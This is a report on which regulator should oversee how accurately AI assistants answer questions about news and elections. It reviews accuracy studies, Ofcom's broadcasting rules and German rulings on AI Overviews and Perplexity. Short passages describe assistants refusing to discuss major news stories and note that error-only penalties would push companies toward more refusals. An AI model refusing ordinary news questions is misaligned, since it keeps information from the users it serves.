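# Which regulator should oversee the accuracy of generative AI about news and public affairs

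## What AI assistants do with news and which regulators could oversee them

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity, that answers questions in its own words. Google's search engine does something similar when it places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its list of links. People ask both about news and politics. Some of the answers are false, and some are true but credited to an organisation that never published the information. In a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters found a significant problem in 45% of the answers they checked.

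A television channel that made such mistakes would have to answer to a regulator, but the companies behind AI assistants mostly do not have to. No body in the UK or the EU has the specific job of checking what assistants tell people about current events. Several existing bodies have powers over part of the problem, but legislators wrote those powers to deal with broadcasting, illegal posts, monopolies and personal data. It is an open question which of these bodies, if any, should take on the job.

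### How many people get news this way

In *News Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the UK communications regulator Ofcom of how people get their news, 21% of adults said they used AI tools for news. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults and asked about the past month. The share was 37% among those aged 25 to 34, and 13% of all respondents had used ChatGPT for news. Ofcom had not asked this before, so the survey can't show how fast use is growing.

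Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people surveyed worldwide used standalone chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source. Ofcom also found that while 73% of UK adults get some news through online intermediaries (social media, search engines, aggregators, AI tools), only 5% get it from intermediaries alone. This is a reason for calm, because most people who pick up something false from an assistant will also come across news from somewhere else, and some of them will notice the error.

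The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether another source is reliable. Across 27 countries, only 9% of people use chatbots for news. Slightly under half of them, or 4% of all respondents, say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original report.

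Some people read AI text when they only meant to search. ICT Business' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* reports that, according to Ofcom, 30% of keyword searches return an AI-supported answer. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds AI Overviews from queries about breaking news but shows them for background questions. A question about polling-day rules looks more like a background question.

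Estimates of AI use around elections depend a lot on the wording of the question. The BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* cites a government study which found that about 13% of eligible UK voters used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* gives the think tank Demos's figure of 20% of UK adults for the local and devolved elections of May 2026, which includes AI search as well as chatbots. The University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI* reports a figure of around 10% for the Scottish Parliament election that month, based on questions about narrower uses, such as researching candidates or checking political claims.

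### How an assistant answers a news question

An AI assistant is built around a language model, which developers train on a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Training produces billions of numerical settings rather than a file of articles, and these settings contain nothing from after the date the training text ends. From them alone, the model can produce a good deal about a subject such as election law, but they hold no reliable record of which document any of it came from. As a result, the facts may be out of date, and where the training text gives little guidance, the model still produces fluent, plausible text. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) gives examples of both errors from the EBU study. When a Canadian evaluator asked ChatGPT whether Türkiye is in the EU, the answer linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European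 Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". No such article exists, and the EU has no official policy by that name.

An AI assistant's stored knowledge is rarely enough for news, so the assistant usually runs a search first. In a process called grounding, software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. In *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary of new rules for Google, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses "grounding" to mean "formulating and fact checking" responses and treats it separately from training.

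Grounding answers in search results fixes many that would otherwise be out of date, but it also introduces errors, because the search can return the wrong page. Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden. The answer matched the page it cited, a 2023 news story, but Sweden had joined in 2024. Another Copilot answer said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC page from 2006, and Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical site on a factual question about Elon Musk. The risk is greater with contested stories. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* points out that an answer on whether a candidate faces criminal charges can depend on whether the search returns the news agency's original report or a rewrite that has dropped the disputed clause.

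The model then writes new sentences based on both the retrieved passages and its training, rather than pasting in the passages. Its answer can therefore be wrong even when the source is correct. In the EBU study, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although the page it cited correctly said that he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The most likely explanation is that the old training text outweighed the new page, though nobody can tell from the answer alone. Shortening a source can also introduce errors. ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" when seven was the figure for the UK.

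The citations come last. In some products the model writes them while generating the answer, and in others separate software matches sentences to pages afterwards. Neither method guarantees that the cited page supports the sentence. Gemini produced addresses for articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that had never existed, and NRK's evaluators worried that readers would suspect the broadcaster of quietly deleting stories on polarising topics. Gemini also credited several statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

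These examples all date from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced the models. The steps are still the same, so errors can get in at the same places.

### Four kinds of error

Yezza and colleagues list dozens of ways an answer can fail. Four broad kinds of failure matter when choosing a regulator, because different laws apply to each.

The most obvious problem is inaccuracy, where a statement is false or out of date. It is also the one that requires whoever enforces the rule to decide what is true.

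An answer can be accurate and still attribute a claim to the wrong source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to forest fires, when the claim came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, which is a serious allegation against an organisation whose reputation depends on impartiality. An official can often check attribution by comparing the answer with the source, without ruling on whether the claim is true. Attribution is therefore much easier to regulate than accuracy, and a competition authority with no expertise in news can do it.

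An answer can also mislead by leaving out context, even if every sentence in it is true. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that scientists analysed in 2024. It omitted the source's explanation that only 29 of those events had enough data to judge, so the relevant proportion was 25 of 29. Apart from the rules for broadcasters, few laws deal with such omissions.

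The fourth kind is opinion presented as fact. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot stated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. The underlying claim may be impossible to prove or disprove, but a regulator could ask for a label showing whose view it is.

Copilot declined to discuss one of Norway's biggest news stories on the grounds that the subject was off-limits. Yezza and colleagues count such refusals as failures. But an assistant that refuses makes no false statements, so a law that penalises only errors gives companies a reason to let it refuse more often.

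### The candidates

Eight kinds of body have a plausible claim to some of the work:

- Media regulators, such as Ofcom and Germany's state media authorities, enforce standards for broadcasters and, in Germany, some duties for services that select and present other people's journalism.
- Online safety regulators (in the UK, Ofcom again) check how platforms and search services handle illegal content and content that harms children.
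- The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges them to assess society-wide risks, including risks to elections.
- Competition authorities can write rules for a dominant firm, as the CMA did in June 2026 when it required Google to give publishers control over the use of their content in AI search features and to attribute that content properly.
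- The authorities that run news bargaining codes in Australia and Canada push platforms to negotiate payment with publishers.
- AI-specific bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, oversee AI models and systems as such.
- Data protection authorities enforce people's rights over information about themselves, including the right to have it corrected.
- Courts hear claims from people and companies whom a false statement has harmed.

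None of these fits neatly, partly because media law has long distinguished between those who publish their own words and those who carry other people's. An assistant draws on other people's reporting but produces new text. Jan Oster, a law professor at Osnabrück, concluded in an expert report that AI answers generally count as the search provider's own content, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Where Search and AI Converge—and the Media Might Fall Silent* (2026). At the same symposium, the institute's director, Wolfgang Schulz, argued that generative AI is making the distinction itself harder to maintain, and that AI systems change within months while regulation takes far longer.

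### Content duties and process duties

The candidate regulators also differ in what they can demand. A content duty is a legal duty to publish accurate information. Someone complains about a particular statement, and the regulator or court decides whether it was false. A process duty is a duty to test for errors, report them and reduce them, and the regulator judges the company's efforts without ruling on single statements. Ofcom has experience of both. It judges what broadcasters put on air, while its job with online services is to see that companies "have effective systems in place to protect users from harm", according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026).

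Content duties developed around fixed texts, such as a news bulletin that goes out once, in the same form to everyone, and is preserved in a recording. An assistant writes a new answer each time, and the wording of the question can change it. Yezza and colleagues found that when broadcasters in different countries asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, the answers appeared to vary with the nationality of the person asking. A Canadian broadcaster got an answer about Canada and Mexico, and a Belgian one got an answer about the EU. A ruling that one such answer was false therefore settles very little about the next, but it gives the person harmed by that answer a finding and perhaps a remedy.

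A process duty copes better with volume and keeps officials out of most, but not all, arguments about individual facts. Someone has to decide what counts as an error before a company can measure its error rate, so designing the test still requires judgments about truth. A company can also fully comply with a process duty while its assistant gives a voter the wrong polling date.

### A test case

An invented case makes the regimes easier to compare. A week before a general election in a country where voters must show photo identification, a voter asks an AI assistant what to bring to the polling station. The assistant answers that voters need no identification, attributes this to the national broadcaster, and links to the broadcaster's report, which correctly tells people to bring photo identification. The assistant makes the same mistake when other voters ask similar questions, though not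 every time.

In a variant, the answer also contains a false claim that a named candidate in the election has a conviction for fraud. The candidate has no convictions of any kind.

Researchers have found AI assistants giving wrong information about elections. Demos tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. Local Government Lawyer reported that the answers contained a wrong election date, wrong advice about identification, a candidate who did not exist, and invented scandals about expenses and nepotism. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives an example from before the American midterms in November 2026. Researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked Anthropic's Claude about registration deadlines in a Michigan congressional district and got dates later than the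 real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic dispute parts of the findings.

In the invented case, the search found the right report from a reliable source, and the link was the only correct part of the answer. The model made the mistake when writing the answer, perhaps because most of its training text was older than the identification rule. A law requiring assistants to use or link to trustworthy news sources would therefore not have prevented the mistake, though a voter who clicked the link would have discovered it.

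The voter may lose the chance to vote, and the broadcaster loses some of its audience's trust even though its report was correct. Nobody can sue for defamation over a false statement about a voting rule, because it isn't about anyone in particular, but a person falsely said to have been convicted might be able to. The case doesn't specify whether the voter used a separate assistant or read a summary at the top of a search page. The two can fall under different rules even if the wording is identical. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision*, for example, distinguishes AI features inside Google's search from its broader generative AI services.

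Regulators also have little time to act. A ruling a month later may change what the company does before the next election, but it comes too late for a voter whom polling staff have already sent home.

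## How the accuracy of news answers is measured

A regulator that wants companies to reduce errors first needs to know how often they occur. Researchers who tested AI assistants on news in 2025 and 2026 published failure rates from under 5% to 45%. Most of that gap comes from differences in what they counted as a failure and how they asked the questions, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing the methods behind them.

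### The EBU–BBC study

The 45% comes from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which reports a joint study by the EBU and the BBC. The 22 broadcasters came from 18 countries, and their journalists worked in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 rounds of 120 answers, or 2,760 in all. The journalists rated 2,709 of them. Some broadcasters added questions about local stories, which brought the total to just over 3,100.

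The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?", and did not try to trick the assistants. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any slant the assistant added to the broadcaster's reporting. The possible ratings on each point were no issues, some issues or significant issues.

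Forty-five percent of answers had a significant issue, and another 36% had a lesser one. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

Gemini's overall figure is far worse than the others', mostly because of its sourcing. The four assistants were about equal on accuracy, at 18% to 22%. A regulator that ranked the companies by the overall figure would mostly be ranking them on sourcing.

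Some of the inaccurate answers were about the law. Gemini told the BBC that a new rule would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the ban covered selling and supplying them. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. A tester could also change the overall rate a great deal by choosing different questions. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

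The BBC had run a first round alone, using answers from December 2024, and published it in February 2025. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, but it might explain the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%. The products also differed, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The clearest improvement was in separating opinion from fact, where significant problems fell from 12% to 3%.

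### Tests of newer models

When it published the study, the EBU called for permanent independent monitoring and was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Other groups have since tested newer models.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run mostly from Stanford University. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers used an AI model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC stories in six languages, then put the questions to six models with web search switched on. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, xAI's Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

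People who ask AI models about the news don't supply five possible answers to choose from. Removing the options from a single day's questions lowered the same models' average accuracy from 87% to about 71%, which more than doubled their error rate.

Small mistakes in the question reduced accuracy even more. The researchers changed one detail in each of a set of questions, as a user who misremembered it might. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. A voter would make the same kind of mistake by asking where to vote "now that the ID rule has gone" when the rule still applies.

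Suzgun and colleagues also sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The search had found nothing useful in 39% of them, and in 33% it had found a source on the same subject that gave different details. The model had overridden what it retrieved with its own reasoning or beliefs in only 8%. If old training text caused the mistake about photo identification in the invented case, that mistake belongs to the last group. A regulator that tested only for such failures would miss most of the errors.

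Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages, partly because the models used English pages to answer Hindi questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have widened the gap. A national regulator would have to test in its own country's languages and from servers in that country.

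In August 2026, the American public radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got a more encouraging result when they put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots did better, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. These falsehoods were of a different kind from those in the Stanford test of false premises, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A search can often find published corrections of widely circulated propaganda, but there are none for a detail that a researcher changed that morning.

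*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the AI summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots. These summaries have also had less testing. The EBU left Google's AI Overviews out of its study because Google often doesn't show them for news questions.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions, including one on voter ID, every day for ten weeks to see how their answers changed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the most sensitive civic questions. But some models gave outdated policies as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which can harm a voter as much as an invented rule.

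### Guesses and refusals

Companies have already replaced the models in the Stanford test. Figures for the models of autumn 2026 cover a narrower matter, how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that lets models decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly.

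According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's figures for late October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest on its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Google's assistant had the worst overall result in the 2025 EBU study, but a year later Google's models guessed least. Although the two tests measure different things, the contrast is a good reason not to treat the 2025 ranking as current.

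These percentages are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. GPT-6.2 Astra also answered more questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A model that answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 21% of all questions. One that answers 55% correctly and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest is wrong on about 2%, but it leaves 43% unanswered. AA-Omniscience isn't a news test, and a model's recall matters less when it can search. Still, the Stanford results suggest that searches often return nothing useful, and a model's tendency to guess probably matters most then.

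How testers count refusals can change a result substantially. NewsGuard found in August 2025 that chatbots gave false answers to 35% of its prompts about false claims in the news, nearly double the rate a year before. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If the earlier rate was about 18% of all prompts, it was about 26% of the prompts they answered. By that measure the chatbots still got worse, but about half of the apparent rise came from their answering more often.

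The EBU's testers left refusals out of their ratings. This made little difference, because the assistants refused only 17 of more than 3,100 questions, but it would have mattered a year earlier. Google's Gemini often declined to answer in the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a test of 100 questions before the UK general election of 2024. An assistant that declines to explain voting rules but links to the electoral authority has arguably done well, while one that declines to discuss a major criminal case has kept news from the user. A regulator would do best to report refusals separately and look at which subjects they concern.

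### Which outlets the answers rely on

Some researchers have measured where answers come from. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four tools and analysed more than 2,500 links for IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none. Gemini didn't use the BBC either. Perplexity used it for 36% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews for 52.5% of the 61 queries that produced one. (The 58% is a share of answers. Most answers have several links, so the Guardian's share of all links would be smaller.)

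Licensing agreements and blocks on access explain part of this. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content. The EBU's results therefore reflect unusual conditions, since every assistant had permission to read the broadcasters' pages.

For the Swiss study *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Perplexity 84 questions in German and French, each several times. News organisations, many of them foreign, accounted for 73% of ChatGPT's citations and 67% of Perplexity's. When the researchers asked which canton the village of Blatten is in, Perplexity cited the World Socialist Web Site more often than Switzerland's public broadcaster.

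Vogler and colleagues in Zurich also checked the answers to their more specific questions and found over 90% of them correct. The EBU's journalists had tested the same two products a few weeks earlier and found significant issues in about a third of answers. Both results can be right, because the Zurich team checked only whether each answer was correct. It did not check whether the answer represented the cited pages fairly, which is where the EBU found the most problems.

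An assistant can be accurate even if it draws on a narrow range of sources. In the Stanford test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but used other outlets to answer 90% of the questions about BBC stories correctly. IPPR's figures are evidence of which publishers get read and paid, and of the range of views users see. A regulator with a duty to protect media pluralism could use them, but they don't measure how often assistants are wrong.

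### How far the figures can be trusted

The EBU's judges had an interest in the result. Public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and in their report they ask policymakers to consider the prominence of their content in AI answers. They were also rating how assistants treated their own journalism. A BBC journalist is well placed to notice a distortion of a BBC report, but may also be quick to call it significant. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a court had cleared the man convicted of the murder, when the police had reopened it while his appeal was under way. The BBC's evaluator thought this materially unfair to the police, but another reader might have recorded only "some issues".

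I̶t would be wrong to dismiss the study for that reason.

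## Media regulators: accuracy rules for broadcasters and Germany's rulings on AI answers

Media regulators have more practice than any other candidate at deciding whether news is accurate. In the UK, Ofcom does this for television and radio, and two self-regulatory bodies, IPSO and Impress, do it for newspapers and news websites. None of the three applies its accuracy rules to AI assistants. In July 2026, Germany's media authorities ruled that German media law covers Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, but the breaches they found did not concern accuracy.

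### How Ofcom enforces accuracy on air

Ofcom regulates commercial broadcasters through licences. A company needs one to run a television channel in the UK, and every licence obliges its holder to follow Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. Holders must also keep recordings of their output for 60 days in television and 42 days in radio. Ofcom can withdraw the licence of a company it no longer considers fit to hold one, as it did with the Russian state channel RT in March 2022. The BBC operates under a royal charter instead, but most of the Code applies to it too.

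The Code requires broadcasters to report news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the kind of programme, so a report on how to vote needs more care than an item about a film premiere. Impartiality means not favouring one side, but doesn't require equal time for every view. Broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air.

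Factual programmes other than news must not materially mislead the audience, which is a looser standard than the one for news. In April 2022 the GB News presenter Mark Steyn compared official figures for people who had and had not received a third Covid vaccination, and concluded that the extra dose was causing more infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The figures were genuine, but Steyn didn't account for differences in age and health between the two groups. Ofcom found the programme misleading. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake when it left out how few of the 219 weather events had enough data to judge.

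Anyone can complain to Ofcom, usually within 20 working days of the broadcast, though complaints about the BBC go to the BBC first. Ofcom can also open a case without a complaint. Its staff check the recording and aim to decide within 15 working days whether the programme may have broken the Code. If they think it may have, Ofcom asks the broadcaster to respond, then publishes a decision. Its target for an investigation has been 50 working days, but hard cases take much longer. The decision on Steyn's programme came in March 2023, almost eleven months after the broadcast.

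Ofcom only publishes a finding for most breaches, and reserves penalties for serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless ones. It can order a broadcaster to air a correction or a statement of Ofcom's findings, forbid a repeat of the programme, and fine a commercial television company up to £250,000 or 5% of its qualifying revenue, whichever is higher. In 2019 it fined RT £200,000 for failing to be impartial in seven programmes.

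### How the press bodies handle mistakes

IPSO, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, covers most of Britain's national newspapers, though not the Guardian or the Financial Times. It enforces the Editors' Code, whose accuracy clause requires newspapers to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. A newspaper that checked a story properly and still got it wrong has met the duty of care, but it must still print the correction. The clause also requires newspapers to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact, but it doesn't require them to be impartial.

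Someone who complains to IPSO normally has to give the newspaper up to 28 days to settle the matter first. If that fails, IPSO's complaints committee decides whether the newspaper broke the Code, and can tell it what kind of correction to publish and where. IPSO can also fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systemic failings, but it fined no one in its first ten years.

Impress, whose members are mostly small and local publishers, has similar rules. Publishers must take all reasonable steps to ensure accuracy, and a correction should normally be as prominent as the original mistake.

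### Why these rules don't reach an assistant

Ofcom's Broadcasting Code applies to television and radio programmes, not to an AI assistant's written answers. A company doesn't need Ofcom's permission to offer an AI assistant in the UK, so Ofcom has no licence conditions to enforce and no licence to withdraw. Ofcom's powers over online services deal mainly with illegal content and harm to children.

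IPSO and Impress get their powers from contracts that publishers choose to sign. No major AI company has signed one, and any that did could leave when the contract ran out.

Extending the Broadcasting Code to assistants unchanged would also make it hard to define which content counts as news, and so where the duty of due accuracy applies. Broadcasters can usually say which of their programmes are news, though the line can be hard to draw. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two Ofcom decisions against GB News because Ofcom had applied a rule for news programmes to a current affairs show. An assistant has no schedule of programmes to classify, and a user may ask about a court case, then the law behind it, then whether the judge was right, all in one conversation.

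### Which parts would carry over

The idea of *due* accuracy would apply well to AI assistants. Few people would want an assistant to treat every question as cautiously as one about polling stations, and a company can add checks for a few sensitive subjects much more easily than for everything. IPSO's duty to take care is also useful, because it concerns what a publisher did before publication. For an AI company, taking care could mean testing the assistant on election questions before an election and fixing the failures, which is effectively a process duty.

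Complaints would work badly as a way to catch an assistant's errors. Thousands of people hear a false statement on a broadcast channel, and some of them already know the truth, whereas an assistant's answer goes to one person, who asked because they didn't know. In the test case, some voters would discover the mistake only when polling staff turned them away, and the broadcaster that the assistant wrongly credited might never hear of it.

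Evidence is also harder to obtain for AI answers than for broadcasts. Ofcom can start from a recording of what everyone saw, but an assistant's answer exists only in the user's history and, if the company keeps it, on the company's servers. A screenshot is easy to fake and may leave out the earlier messages that led to the answer. A regulator could ask the questions itself, as the EBU's journalists did, but this would show how often an assistant makes mistakes, not what a particular voter read. It could also require companies to keep a sample of real answers with names removed. That would be more informative but more intrusive, because questions about politics can reveal how someone intends to vote.

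Corrections are a promising remedy for wrong AI answers. A broadcaster's correction reaches whoever happens to be watching. Unlike a broadcaster or newspaper, an AI company can in principle search its records for conversations about voter identification and notify the people who had them, a week before the election if it finds the mistake in time. But the company would have to search private conversations for the wrong answers, probably with another AI model that makes mistakes of its own, and it couldn't reach people who had used the assistant without an account. Correcting the underlying fault is harder still, since the answers vary with the wording of the question.

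Penalties for repeated breaches make sense when breaches are rare. A service that answers millions of questions a day will repeat almost any mistake, however careful the company is, so a regulator would need to decide what error rate is too high. Ofcom's rulings on single programmes offer little guidance on where to set that limit.

Impartiality would be the hardest part of the broadcasting rules to apply to AI assistants. On matters of political controversy, a broadcaster can sometimes balance one programme with another in the same series. An assistant's user sees only the answers to their own questions, so they can't see any balance across all users.

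### Germany's rules for search engines

Germany's 16 states, not the federal government, make most of its media law. They do this through the State Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*), which took effect in November 2020. Fourteen state media authorities enforce the treaty, and two of them each cover two states. The authorities decide jointly on nationwide services through the Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK).

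The treaty already had rules for search engines when ChatGPT appeared. It treats a service that selects and presents other people's journalism as a media intermediary, and it gives larger intermediaries duties meant to protect the variety of news that people can find. In its first decisions under these rules, announced in *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021), ZAK objected to Google's giving priority in its search results to gesund.bund.de, the federal government's health portal. It dismissed four complaints from regional publishers about Google News Showcase, a licensed news product. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal newsletter, ZAK saw strong arguments that Showcase was a media platform, which has different rules, rather than an intermediary.

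The decision on the health portal shows that fairness to publishers can conflict with accuracy. Google had favoured an official source of medical information, which was probably good for accuracy, but ZAK objected because this put other health publishers at a disadvantage.

*German media regulator urges YouTube to comply with transparency obligations* (Etteldorf, 2023) reports that in June 2023 the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein accused Google, which owns YouTube, of failing to tell the platform's users why they were shown particular content. So when AI summaries appeared above Google's search results, the authorities already had rules and some experience of applying them to Google.

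### What AI answers do to the range of news

The authorities commissioned two expert reports on AI answers. Lewandowski's *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt* (2025) compared Google and Bing with newer services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT and examined how AI answers affect the range of information and opinion. AI answers reduce visits to the websites they draw on, and so reduce the income that pays for good journalism. They may therefore favour material that doesn't need income from readers, which could be public broadcasting but could equally be corporate publicity or propaganda. Lewandowski also acknowledged that AI answers can increase the variety of information available, and was unsure whether users who already have an answer still care about the sources.

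This argument is about pluralism and only indirectly about accuracy. If publishers lose the money that funds their reporting, assistants will eventually have worse pages to search, but that does not explain why an assistant misstates a correct page.

The authorities drew a stronger conclusion when the report came out in October 2025, saying that AI answers "create new content and displace established information sources", according to heise online's *AI Overviews*. Whether the content is new in the legal sense matters because a company generally bears full responsibility for what it publishes itself, while EU law limits its responsibility for what others publish through its service.

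### Whose words are they?

In the second report, *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, Oster and Busch (2026) addressed that question and explained why Oster thinks AI answers are normally the provider's own content.

Invented statements are the easiest case, because a made-up fact that appears on no website can't be attributed to an outside author. Summaries of real pages are harder, but Oster and Busch reach the same conclusion. When an assistant reduces an academic article to bullet points, the selection, wording and emphasis are new, and the article's author might well disagree with them. The exception is a passage that users can clearly recognise as someone else's, such as a marked quotation.

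The main precedent is a 2013 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, which suggests further words as someone types a search. Although the suggestions came from what other users had typed, the court treated them as Google's own content because Google's software had connected the words. A court in Kiel later took a similar view of false business information that a company had generated automatically. The court considered the company involved in the process because it had deliberately chosen to use AI to answer its users' queries.

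Oster and Busch think courts should hold AI search companies responsible even if the content still belonged to the original publishers, because the services reword, condense and mix their sources. A company can lose its protection for other people's content by presenting it as its own, exercising editorial control over it, or playing an active part in communicating it.

The media authorities commissioned this report, so it isn't independent support for the ruling that ZAK announced in July. However, a Munich civil court had already reached the same view on 28 May, in a case that the authorities had not brought. The court held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in AI Overviews, which it treated as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). Oster and Busch also discuss arguments against their own position at length, particularly on whether the EU's Digital Services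 Act applies to AI search, and describe the legal uncertainty as considerable.

Treating AI answers as a company's own doesn't mean the company must check each one before a user sees it. In the autocomplete case, the court held Google responsible for its suggestions but required it to check them only once it knew of a violation, for example from a complaint by the person concerned. The court thought checking everything in advance would make the service unreasonably difficult to run. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI answers, an assistant could keep giving false information about an election until somebody noticed and complained.

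### What ZAK decided

In mid-January 2026, the authority for Berlin and Brandenburg had opened proceedings to examine Perplexity, and the one for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein had opened proceedings to examine Google. ZAK announced the outcome on 14 July. Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law* quotes a statement by ZAK's chairman, Thorsten Schmiege: "AI search engines and chatbots are content providers." ZAK added that the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that carry other people's content did not apply.

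ZAK also found that the same services act as media intermediaries, because they choose which sources to link to beside or below an answer. Unternehmen-Heute's *Medienaufsicht* quotes ZAK's reasoning that Google's prominent AI answers made the traditional list of links harder to find.

A service can be both a content provider and an intermediary, and the case against Google depended on Google being both. A search engine that puts its own article above everyone else's may be treating other publishers unfairly, because people rely on it to find their articles, whereas a newspaper can put its own article at the top of its front page without treating anyone unfairly. Schmiege has said the authorities will have to decide case by case which rules apply, depending on how a service uses AI.

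Press accounts differ on what ZAK found. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* reports that ZAK found only Google had discriminated, and that it faulted Perplexity for not providing transparency information or designating a representative in Germany. Hartung, in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*, writes that both companies broke the ban on discrimination. The Decoder's version fits ZAK's reasoning better, since Perplexity has no traditional list of search results to push down the page.

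ZAK told the companies to correct the faults. According to Hartung, this means they must stop obstructing providers of journalism, publish the required information about how they select content, and name someone in Germany who can receive official documents. The orders took effect immediately, and the companies had a month to appeal. Google said it would appeal, and argued that ZAK had failed to recognise how people's search habits were changing. Perplexity declined to comment.

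The ruling pleased publishers. Christine Jury-Fischer, managing director of Corint Media, which manages rights for publishers and broadcasters, told Hartung that it gave them hope of remaining visible. The orders might achieve that, but The Decoder doubts that moving links higher would help much, because few people click on a source once they think they have their answer.

### Which of the treaty's rules concern truth

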